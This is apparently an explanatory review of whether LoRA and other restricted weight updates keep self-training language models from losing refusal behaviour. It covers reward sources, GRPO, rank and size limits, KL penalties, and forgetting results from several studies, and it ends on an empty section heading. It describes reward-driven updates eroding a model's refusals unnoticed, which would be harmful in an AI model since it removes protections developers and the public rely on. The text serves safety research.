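# Low-rank and restricted weight updates as a guard against safety drift in self-training language models

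## Self-training, drift and what it means to limit an update

Self-training is the practice of updating a language model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces, using tasks, answers or rewards that the model itself generates, with little or no human checking of each step. Developers use it because human-written problems and human-graded answers are expensive to collect, and because competent graders become scarce as models approach expert level in a subject. The main safety worry is drift, an unintended change from the model's behaviour before self-training. The behaviour at stake is often refusal. Developers put considerable work into training chat models to decline harmful requests, but thousands of further training steps on self-generated arithmetic or coding problems include no examples of refusal.

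One proposed guard restricts how the weights can change and leaves the data and the reward alone. The best-known restriction is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an efficient training method that can change each weight matrix in only a few directions. Other restrictions keep updates away from directions that researchers believe carry safety behaviour. Whether these restrictions help depends partly on what "limiting an update" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

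### One round of self-training

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete self-training loop in which one model both proposes and solves tasks. As proposer, the model is given a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new one, for example a short program with an input. A Python interpreter runs the program, and if no error occurs, the output is stored as the correct answer. As solver, the same model is given the program and the input and predicts the output. The interpreter compares the prediction with the stored answer, and a match earns a reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded proposals and solutions more probable. The changed model writes the tasks for the next round.

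That last step separates self-training from ordinary fine-tuning, where the dataset stays put while the model moves. Here each update also alters the source of the next batch of data, so a small shift in one round can carry over into what the model practises in the next. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the loop as θ′ = f(θ, τ, r). The new system θ′ depends on the old system θ, on the record τ of what it did with a task, and on the feedback r. (Their θ includes memory and tools as well as weights.)

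Nothing in such a loop guarantees that an accepted change is a good one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), divides each round into generating candidate changes, selecting one and committing it, and does not assume that the committed change improves capability or safety. If the selection rule scores only task success, it will accept an update that raises task success even if the update also weakens refusals. The survey calls the gradual version "safety-property erosion", in which successive updates weaken a previously reliable constraint even as task performance rises. It distinguishes this from capability loss. A model can lose general knowledge and still refuse harmful requests, or keep its knowledge and stop refusing, so a steady score on general-knowledge tests does not show whether refusals survived.

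### Where the reward comes from

Rewards can come from people, from an outside check or from the model's own outputs.

With human labels, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Its scores then train the language model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with verifiable rewards, which depend on whether a response matches a known answer or its code passes a check when run.

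A self-generated reward is computed from the model's own outputs, without human judgments or an answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) sort these "intrinsic" rewards into two families in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* The first rewards agreement. The model generates many answers to the same question, the most common one is treated as correct, and every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1. The second rewards confidence, for instance by favoring text in which the model put most of its probability on a single next word at each step. Both depend on agreement or confidence going along with correctness. Suppose a model gives the answer 42 ten times and 40 six times, and 40 is right. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each of the ten wrong answers and nothing to the six correct ones, so the update makes 42 even more common.

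Real systems mix the sources. In *Absolute Zero* the solver's reward comes from the interpreter, but the proposer's depends on how often the model solves the proposed task. If the average success rate over several attempts is s, the proposer earns 1 − s, or zero when s is 0 or 1. A task that the model solves one time in four earns 0.75. So the interpreter verifies the answers, but the model's own success rate influences which tasks it practises. Verifying answers also doesn't test the model's conduct, since confirming that a program prints 51 doesn't show whether the model would still refuse to help write a virus.

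Many of these systems turn rewards into weight changes with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of answers and scores them, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the average become more probable, and those below it become less probable. With four answers of which one is correct, the scores 1, 0, 0, 0 become about +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. GRPO works the same way whatever produced the scores, so an experimenter can replace an answer key with a majority vote without changing the rest of the training code.

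### LoRA and what it trains

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices that multiply the signals passing through the network. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original matrix W₀ and learning only an addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is a tall, thin d × r matrix and A is a short, wide r × k matrix. The user chooses the rank r and the constant α. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so at the first step BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before.

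A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size and the example used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), holds 16,777,216 values. At rank 8, B and A hold 4096 × 8 = 32,768 values each, so the update trains 65,536 values, or 0.39% of the number in the full matrix.

The pair of thin matrices is called an adapter. If a developer stores it separately, removing it restores the original model. The developer can instead merge it by computing W once and keeping only the result. A merged model runs as fast as the original, but the next round of training starts from the changed weights.

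Hu and colleagues developed LoRA to save memory and storage, because keeping a full copy of a model with 175 billion weights for every task was expensive. They were not trying to preserve safety behaviour. The idea of using LoRA to guard against safety drift came from considering its constraint on weight updates for a different purpose.

### Four limits that are easy to confuse

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. The simplest case is a rank-one update, which has the form σuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length one and σ is a positive number. For an input x, this update adds σ(v·x)u to the output. The output therefore shifts along u in proportion to how far x points along v. If x is at right angles to v, the update doesn't change the output.

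Rank counts directions, so limiting it does not limit the size of the update. The usual measure of a matrix's size, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), is here just σ, which can take any value. With σ = 0.001 the update is negligible, and with σ = 1000 it can overwhelm the effect of the original matrix, but the rank is one in both cases. Conversely, a 4096 by 4096 matrix with 0.001 in each diagonal position and zeros elsewhere has full rank, 4096, but a Frobenius norm of only 0.064.

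Ordinary training does not inherently keep the rank of weight updates low. Each token of text contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, which the algorithm uses to update the weights, and the full gradient averages many of these matrices. That average can have any rank up to the maximum for the matrix, and it stays close to rank one only if the individual contributions mostly point in the same direction. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites the rank-one contributions as support for the view that a single direction dominates in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but they are not enough to establish it by themselves.

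The size of the change therefore has to be limited separately. The factor α/r in the LoRA formula comes closest to doing this, and *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes α as scaling the magnitude of the adaptation. But α doesn't cap that magnitude, since the entries of A and B can keep growing. Hu and colleagues remark that, with a common optimiser and a suitable starting scale, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. The factor can also confound comparisons between ranks. If α stays at 16 while the rank goes from 8 to 64, the multiplier α/r falls from 2 to 0.25, and any difference between the two runs could come from the rank or from the scale. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) avoids this by setting α to twice the rank everywhere, which holds the multiplier at 2. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) proves a limit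 on the size of the first training step only. If the rows of A start out perpendicular and of length one, the first LoRA step is no larger in Frobenius norm than the first step of full fine-tuning.

A directional limit restricts which directions an update may use, whereas LoRA restricts only how many. At rank 8, training uses whichever eight directions raise the reward fastest. A directional guard typically deletes the part of each update that lies in a protected subspace, which is a chosen set of directions in weight space. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the protected output directions, the guard replaces an update ΔW with (I − UUᵀ)ΔW, where I is the identity matrix. The result can still have high rank and be any size. Without the guard, even a rank-one adapter can lie exactly along a protected direction. The guard's weakness is that someone must first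 find the right directions to protect.

The remaining kind of limit ignores the weights and restricts the model's outputs, usually through the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero when the two agree everywhere and grows as they separate. The order matters. Take a model that refuses some request 99% of the time and, after training, only 50% of the time, and suppose for simplicity that "refuse" and "comply" are its only two outputs. With the new model as P the divergence is about 1.61, and with the old model as P it is about 0.64. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning normally penalises the version with the new model first, estimated on text that the model generates during training and compared with a frozen reference model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, a study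 of forgetting, use the version with the old model first and measure it on the prompts of the new task. They also measure the size of the weight change, its rank and the KL divergence as separate quantities, which many discussions of LoRA do not.

How much a KL penalty can protect against safety drift depends on the prompts used to compute it and the reference model it is measured from. A penalty computed only on mathematics problems can stay near zero while the model's answers to harmful requests change, because the calculation includes no harmful requests. The iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference model to the current model at the start of each iteration, so the penalty restrains change within each iteration but does not limit the total change over many iterations. Some experimenters, including Shenfeld and colleagues, use GRPO without the penalty, so knowing that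 a model was trained with GRPO is not enough to tell whether any limit on its outputs was in force.

### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Researchers count refusals either by matching phrases or by asking another language model to judge. The phrase matcher in *INSEP* (2026) looks for 23 strings, such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", in the first 150 characters of a reply. This is quick, but it wrongly counts a reply as a refusal if the reply opens with an apology and then supplies the instructions. The judge model in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) follows written rules that count a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and an on-topic reply without usable specifics as a refusal. Two studies could therefore report different refusal rates for the same transcripts.

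The refusal rate also has to be read alongside other measures. A model damaged by training may produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor useful to a criminal, so *INSEP* scores coherence and harm separately. A model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate but is useless, so *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) measures an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

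### The case for the guard, and two readings of it

Hu and colleagues conjectured that the weight change needed for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that a few directions are enough to learn it. If so, full fine-tuning leaves thousands of directions in every matrix that the task doesn't need, where quirks of the training data can accumulate as side effects, and a low-rank adapter removes most of these directions with little loss in task performance. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, describe the related hypothesis that training fewer parameters keeps a model from diverging far from its base, and their finding that LoRA forgets less is consistent with it. Geometry also gives some support, because eight random directions in a 4096-dimensional space capture on average only 8/4096, or about 0.2%, of the squared length of any given vector.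 If refusals depended on a direction unrelated to the task, a rank-8 update would barely affect it.

Limiting the update is also practical. Shao and colleagues point out that developers have little control over the data in self-training, which makes it hard to mix in safety examples as they would in ordinary fine-tuning. Developers can still set the rank of the update, even when the model writes too many problems for them to read and they don't know beforehand which behaviour is at risk.

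The assumption of randomness is doubtful because training selects directions that raise the reward. An update that makes a model more likely to give some kind of answer may directly alter whatever makes it refuse. If refusal depends on very few directions, changing one is enough to damage it. The rank cap also applies to each matrix separately, so small changes in successive layers can combine into an effect that none of them would produce alone. The setup in *When Gradient Importance Lies*, for example, attaches adapters to seven matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 in all, which at rank 32 gives 36.9 million trained values in a fairly small model.

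If a low-rank run shows less drift than a full one, the limit may be capping drift or only slowing it. In the first case, an adapter of that rank cannot express the harmful change, so drift rises to some ceiling and stays there however long training continues. In the second, the low-rank model reaches the same place after more steps. A developer could leave a self-training loop running if drift is capped, but would need to keep testing and be ready to stop if it is only slowed.

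The two readings look alike at any single checkpoint. Telling them apart requires long runs, with comparisons at equal task improvement as well as at equal numbers of steps. As Biderman and colleagues observe, it is trivial that a model which changes less will forget less. An adapter that preserves refusals by learning half as much may be no better than full fine-tuning stopped early. The most direct test would vary the rank, take the reward from the model's own outputs and count refusals throughout a long run. Published experiments tend to do one or two of these.

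## Supervised fine-tuning: what low-rank updates learn and forget

The claim that LoRA protects earlier behaviour comes mainly from experiments on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts collected beforehand. These experiments measure general knowledge and skills, such as common-sense reasoning and trivia, but not how often the model refuses requests. They are relevant to safety drift only by analogy. If limiting weight updates preserves abilities unrelated to the training, it may also preserve refusals.

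### The code and mathematics experiments

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta base model with seven billion weights, on code and on mathematics, each in two ways. In continued pretraining, the model read up to 20 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of raw Python code or mathematical web pages. In instruction tuning, it read questions with answers, 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics, making up to 16 passes through each set. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 on every dataset. For LoRA, they attached adapters to all the large matrices in each layer and set α to twice the rank. They searched for a good learning rate for each method.

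Two benchmarks measured learning. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems with automatic tests, and GSM8K has grade-school math word problems. The measure of forgetting was the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests largely unrelated to the training. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In WinoGrande, it picks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge, it answers school science questions. A higher average means the model retained more, and random guessing would score about 0.33.

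On code, LoRA retained much more. After 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 and the rank-256 model 0.617. After 16 passes of instruction tuning, the fully fine-tuned model had fallen to 0.414, not far above guessing, while the rank-64 model scored 0.509.

On mathematics the gap nearly vanished. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens, the rank-256 model scored 0.616 and the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.618, up from 0.613 at 16 billion. In instruction tuning, the final scores were 0.567 for rank 256 and 0.559 for full fine-tuning. Forgetting in continued pretraining was probably mild because the mathematical web pages consist largely of ordinary English sentences, which resemble Llama's earlier training data. Training on a broad mixture of chat, science, code and mathematics examples also did little damage. After two passes, full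 fine-tuning retained slightly more than rank 16 (0.660 against 0.650), but it later fell behind (0.621 against 0.657 after six passes).

The code results also show how forgetting develops over time. These are the retention scores during instruction tuning on code:

| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
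| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

At rank 16, scores held steady for eight passes and then began to fall. At ranks 64 and 256, they fell as they did under full fine-tuning, but later. Forgetting reached no clear limit in any row, so low-rank updates seem to slow forgetting rather than cap it. However, 16 passes is a short run compared with a self-training loop that a developer leaves on for months.

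### Whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less

LoRA also learned less code. After 20 billion tokens of training, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 22.4% for LoRA at rank 256 and 16.2% at rank 16. Readers can use the published scores to compare checkpoints that learned about the same amount.

In continued pretraining on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 21.8% on HumanEval after 4 billion tokens, close to the rank-256 LoRA model's final 22.4%. Its retention score at that point was 0.599, which is 0.018 below the LoRA model's 0.617. The gap between the two final checkpoints was 0.072, so about three quarters of LoRA's apparent protection in this setting came from learning less.

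The result was different for instruction tuning on code, where the rank-256 adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot far less. The rank-256 model solved 49.8% of the problems after four passes, with a retention score of 0.631. Full fine-tuning needed eight passes to reach 49.7%, and by then its retention had dropped to 0.446. When Biderman and colleagues sampled answers with more randomness, however, full fine-tuning solved more problems on the first try. They also tried weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, but models trained with either one forgot about as much as with unrestrained full fine-tuning.

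In mathematics, by contrast, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA at similar retention. At a retention score of 0.599 during instruction tuning, the fully fine-tuned model solved 64.1% of the GSM8K problems and the rank-256 LoRA model solved 62.5%. The difference was larger in continued pretraining, where the two models ended with nearly equal retention but the fully fine-tuned model scored 29.3% on GSM8K and the LoRA model 20.2%.

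The favourable result for code also depended on a high rank. A rank-256 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix trains 2,097,152 values, an eighth of the number in the matrix, and most users of LoRA choose ranks between 8 and 64. At rank 16 the model retained the most but solved only 35.8% of the HumanEval problems after four passes, when full fine-tuning solved 47.0%. A developer who wanted the protection of a low rank would have paid for it in coding ability. (The price may be lower in reinforcement learning, which seems to need far less capacity.)

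These tasks also cast doubt on Hu and colleagues' conjecture that fine-tuning needs only a few directions. Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and counted the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance in the difference. One 4096 by 4096 matrix needed more than 1,500. Across the model, even the earliest checkpoint in continued pretraining on code had a change with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and the rank grew with further training. A low-rank solution may still exist, since the extra directions may contribute little to the task. But full fine-tuning does spread its changes over thousands of directions, as the case for the guard assumes. These measurements don't show whether those many small changes cause forgetting.

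### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether LoRA forgets less when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64 reached about the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. They then measured how well each model could still predict missing words in a sample of RoBERTa's original training text. Full fine-tuning had reduced this ability more than LoRA on every task. Since both methods had learned the tasks about equally well, LoRA's advantage here did not come from learning less.

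They also found settings in which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. At rank 8, varying only the learning rate gave similar task accuracy after five passes, but at large learning rates the LoRA models lost more of their original language ability than the fully fine-tuned model did. Holding α at 8, instead of raising it with the rank, also made forgetting worse while leaving task accuracy about the same. The rank was capped in all these runs, so the cap can't have been what kept forgetting low in the runs that forgot less.

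Shuttleworth and colleagues base their explanation on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces σuvᵀ. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the v vectors. Pieces with a large singular value, σ, have the strongest effect on the signals passing through the matrix. After full fine-tuning, each of the strongest pieces still closely resembled a piece of the original matrix, but after LoRA, some of them resembled nothing in the original. The researchers call these new directions intruder dimensions.

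The formal test uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A vector u from the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every u vector of the original matrix falls below a chosen threshold. Such a vector can exist even though the original vectors span the whole space, because it can have a small component along each of them. In 4096 dimensions, a vector with equal components along all the original vectors has a cosine similarity of 1/√4096, about 0.016, with each.

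A low-rank update easily produces intruders because it concentrates its whole effect in a few directions. For example, adding λvvᵀ to a matrix, where v is a random unit vector and λ is larger than any of the matrix's singular values, makes v the dominant direction even though it is nearly perpendicular to each of the original ones. In the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning almost never had any among its ten strongest directions. A rank-2048 adapter for mathematics also had none.

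Models with more intruders tended to forget more, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and 0.59 for the Llama models. To test whether intruders cause the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix of trained models. In a rank-256 model trained for mathematics, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered task accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit did not come simply from making the weights smaller.

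The causal evidence is good, but the size of the effect varies. In a rank-256 code model, the same cut removed only 12.8% of the forgetting and 4.3% of the accuracy. In a rank-16 mathematics model, it removed 46.5% of the forgetting but also 15% of the accuracy. Intruder dimensions therefore account for part of the forgetting under LoRA, and in some models they also contain part of what was learned.

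Intruders seem to come from the low rank itself, which is a problem for a guard that relies on low rank. Full fine-tuning makes many small changes, while LoRA makes a few concentrated ones, which can do more harm if they grow large. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Each task added its own intruders, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, with the worst results at the lowest ranks. The procedure resembles a self-training loop that merges its adapter after every round, except that people chose all six datasets in advance.

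### The size of the update and where it points

If a few large directions cause much of the damage, the size of an update should matter as well as its rank. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2026) analyses this with a simplified model of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. In the model, tokens are particles that move a little at each layer and gather into clusters, and displacement of the clusters stands in for forgetting.

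One result concerns random adapters in a network with L layers, where each layer moves the tokens by a step proportional to 1/L. A random update of size η adds a push of about η/L at every layer. Independent random pushes partly cancel, as in a random walk, so their total grows with the square root of the number of layers and comes to about √L × η/L = η/√L. If η is much smaller than √L, this total is negligible and the tokens stay near their original cluster. Once η reaches about √L, the total is no longer negligible. With 100 layers, an update of size 1 gives a total of about 0.1, and one of size 10 gives about 1. Pushes that all point the same way don't cancel, so an update of size 1 repeated at every layer would add up to 1.

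The authors checked the prediction on Qwen 3 0.6B by adding random matrices of ranks from 4 to 256 to its weights. The loss on ordinary text depended on the Frobenius norm of the added matrices but not on their rank. With trained adapters, the norm still mattered a great deal, but the rank also made a difference.

Koubbi and colleagues found that training steered low-rank adapters towards a direction that the original model relied on heavily. In each layer, they measured how much of the original matrix's strongest input direction lay within the adapter's directions, scaled so that a random adapter of the same rank would score 1 on average. Trained adapters consistently scored above 1, and at ranks 8 and 32 the score rose during training. This weakens the geometric argument for the guard, which treats the adapter's directions as random. Koubbi and colleagues did not check whether the same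 happens with a direction that governs refusals.

The disturbance also reached earlier layers as training went on. Early in training, the model's internal signals stayed within 20% of the original's until about layer 28, but by the end they crossed that threshold at about layer 16. The theory is limited because it assumes a single attention unit repeated identically at every layer and does not model how training chooses the update. It usefully separates the size of an update from its rank, and the experiment with random matrices directly supports this separation. Neither quantity describes what the model does with its inputs, and Shenfeld and colleagues instead found that forgetting follows the KL divergence from the original model.

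### Penalising changes to sensitive weights

A developer can add a limit on size to the limit on rank. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposed LaLoRA, which trains an ordinary adapter but charges it for moving weights that matter to older abilities. The method first runs the original model on a few examples of what the developer wants to preserve. For each adapter weight θᵢ it computes a sensitivity Fᵢ, the squared gradient on those examples, which is large when a small change in that weight would strongly affect the model's predictions. Training then minimises

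task loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ⁰ is the weight's starting value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Sensitive weights become expensive to move, and the others stay almost free.

Plain LoRA still forgot a good deal in the experiments. Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B at rank 16 on GSM8K and measured forgetting with the same three multiple-choice tests as Biderman and colleagues. Plain LoRA averaged 60.9% on those tests after training. A moderate penalty raised this to 64.9%, while GSM8K accuracy went from 24.8% to 24.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The strongest penalty raised retention by 5 points but lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2.5 points. When trained on MATH, a harder set of problems, plain LoRA had lost about 5.5 points on the forgetting tests by the time its MATH accuracy peaked.

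It is less certain how much the sensitivities contribute. A simpler penalty treats every adapter weight equally, so it limits only the size of the update. On GSM8K, it could also raise retention to 65.7%, but accuracy on the new task fell to 18.4%, compared with 24.9% for LaLoRA at the same retention. So on GSM8K, the sensitivities mainly helped preserve learning of the new task. On MATH, the simpler penalty did about as well as LaLoRA.

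LaLoRA needs examples of the abilities at risk. The main experiments used the same three test families to compute the sensitivities and to measure forgetting, which could make the method look more effective than it is. In a separate check, however, sensitivities from WinoGrande alone reduced forgetting on all three families, so some of the protection extends to abilities without their own examples. One batch of examples from each family gave most of the benefit. A developer could in principle use harmful requests paired with refusals as the examples, but these experiments did not include any.

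### Updating a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning limits an update in another way, by changing only weights that the new material uses and other text rarely does. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested it at Meta on a model with 1.3 billion weights. In one middle layer they replaced the usual matrices with a table of a million memory slots, each holding a vector. For every token, the model looks up a small number of slots and mixes their contents. Training freezes everything else and updates only the few hundred slots that score highest on

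(share of this batch's lookups that went to the slot) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1)).

Here N is the number of batches in a background sample of general text, and n is the number of those in which the model read the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that the model read in all of them scores log(1) = 0 and ranks last, however often the model reads it while processing the new material. A slot that it read in none has its share multiplied by about 6.9. The filter therefore protects slots that serve general purposes such as grammar. When Lin and colleagues ranked slots by lookups alone, the model forgot more.

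In one experiment, a model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another and was then tested on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score there fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% after LoRA and by 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which had learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. LoRA's score fell this much even with its best-performing rank and α. Training on a narrow stream of single facts evidently makes LoRA forget more than training on the varied code examples did.

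The comparison was not quite even, because sparse memory fine-tuning used a plain optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), while LoRA and full fine-tuning used a more elaborate one called AdamW. With the plain optimiser, LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot less than with AdamW, but they also learned fewer of the new facts. When all three used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot least. A bigger practical obstacle is that the sparse method needs a model with memory slots, which most existing models don't have.

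*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added memory slots to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained it on medical exam questions. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 25.6% to 25.2% with the sparse method, to 19.3% with LoRA at rank 16 and to 16.3% with full fine-tuning. The sparse method could change about 44 million values over the whole run, and LoRA only 9 million, so the number of trainable weights does not by itself predict forgetting. Gupta, Shah and colleagues suggest that locality matters more, because a LoRA adapter acts on every input, whereas a change to a memory slot affects only inputs that read it.

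This time, though, the sparse method improved less than the others on the new task, gaining 2.5 percentage points on the medical questions, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. A variant that could also adjust how strongly the memory influenced each layer gained 3.4 points, but its trivia accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

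## Reinforcement learning with a rank-one adapter

In supervised fine-tuning on code, a rank-16 adapter learned noticeably less than full fine-tuning. The gap seems to be much smaller in reinforcement learning, which many self-training systems use. There, even a rank-one adapter, the smallest that LoRA allows, can match full fine-tuning. This helps developers who are short of memory, but it weakens the case for low rank as a guard against safety drift, because an adapter that can learn everything the reward reinforces can also learn behavior the developer did not intend.

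### Matching full fine-tuning at rank one

The main evidence comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The team varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each condition. Low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning throughout reinforcement learning, but in supervised training they matched it only at first and then fell behind, as if they had run out of capacity.

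For the main reinforcement learning runs, the team trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding correct final answers. They avoided Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, because its pretraining included data that improves its performance in mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. The algorithm was similar to GRPO. Rank-one LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs.

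The team then trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset. Training curves for the different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical, and scores on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, were similar. The models also learned the same behaviors, such as backtracking and checking their own work. These experiments tested only mathematics, with a verifiable reward, and did not count refusals.

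Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices, which process each token separately, even when both had about the same number of trained values.

The learning rate also matters. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. In a formula fitted to supervised runs on 14 Llama and Qwen models, the ratio was 9.8. Preliminary evidence suggested a ratio of about 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. LoRA starts slowly because B is zero at first, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, but the team could not fully explain the factor of ten.

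Rank made little difference to the best learning rate. The product BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, each with the same expected first update. The LoRA formula divides this sum by r, which makes it an average, so the expected first change to the model is the same at every rank.

LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning. If a researcher studying drift trains both methods at the full fine-tuning rate, the LoRA model will probably learn less and drift less, and the researcher could easily mistake slow training for a protective effect of LoRA.

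A low learning rate may also explain the main contrary result. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With a rank-1 adapter, the model averaged 40.5% on six benchmarks, the same as before training. Rank 32 reached 42.5% and full fine-tuning 44.9%. They concluded that reinforcement learning needs some minimum number of trained values. However, their main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, and the other rates they tested for LoRA were all lower. Rank 16 scored 43.9%, higher than rank 32, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The result shows that rank 1 can fail with an untuned training setup, but it doesn't establish that rank 1 lacks capacity.

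### Counting bits against parameters

Thinking Machines Lab expected rank one to be enough because a pass-or-fail reward contains very little information. One bit is the amount needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability p, learning the result provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and zero when the model always passes or always fails.

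Longer answers, even those of thousands of tokens, don't raise the limit on how much information about the reward the update can contain. In this kind of reinforcement learning, each answer contributes a direction multiplied by its advantage, a single number equal to the answer's reward minus the group's average. The direction depends only on the current weights and the text the model wrote, so it would be the same whatever the reward. The update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does.

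In the MATH run, the team trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, that gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trained values.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much information an adapter's trained values can store. They trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so an adapter could only get better at predicting them by memorising them. LoRA stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained value, and rank-one adapters on Qwen2.5 models stored 2 to 2.5. At 2 bits each, the 3 million values could store 6 million bits, almost 19 times what the rewards could supply.

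Supervised training requires far more adapter capacity than reinforcement learning. Ordinary text gives a language model roughly one bit of information per token, so memorising 10,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each could take about 10 million bits, more than the same rank-one adapter can hold. Learning the general method in those solutions would take fewer bits, but nobody knows how many.

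Tan and colleagues also compared supervised training and GRPO directly, using a rank-4 adapter on a small Qwen model. On three-digit addition, both reached about 94% accuracy, but supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while GRPO stored about 57. In another task, they planted random two-digit codes that the model could learn only by memorising them. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in these codes. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so was rarely rewarded.

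The 57 bits are a reason not to overinterpret the one-bit limit. The model already gave the right sum most of the time, and whenever it did, GRPO reinforced the whole answer. Tan and colleagues conclude that the limit applies to answers the model does not produce, and does not prevent the model from storing answers it often produces.

A chat model may need very few bits to start complying with requests it used to decline, since it already knows how to write helpful answers, whereas it would need many to learn a secret formula it has never seen. The one-bit limit also applies only to information about the reward, not to the size of the update or the random changes caused by the text the model happened to sample.

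### Twenty-six bytes

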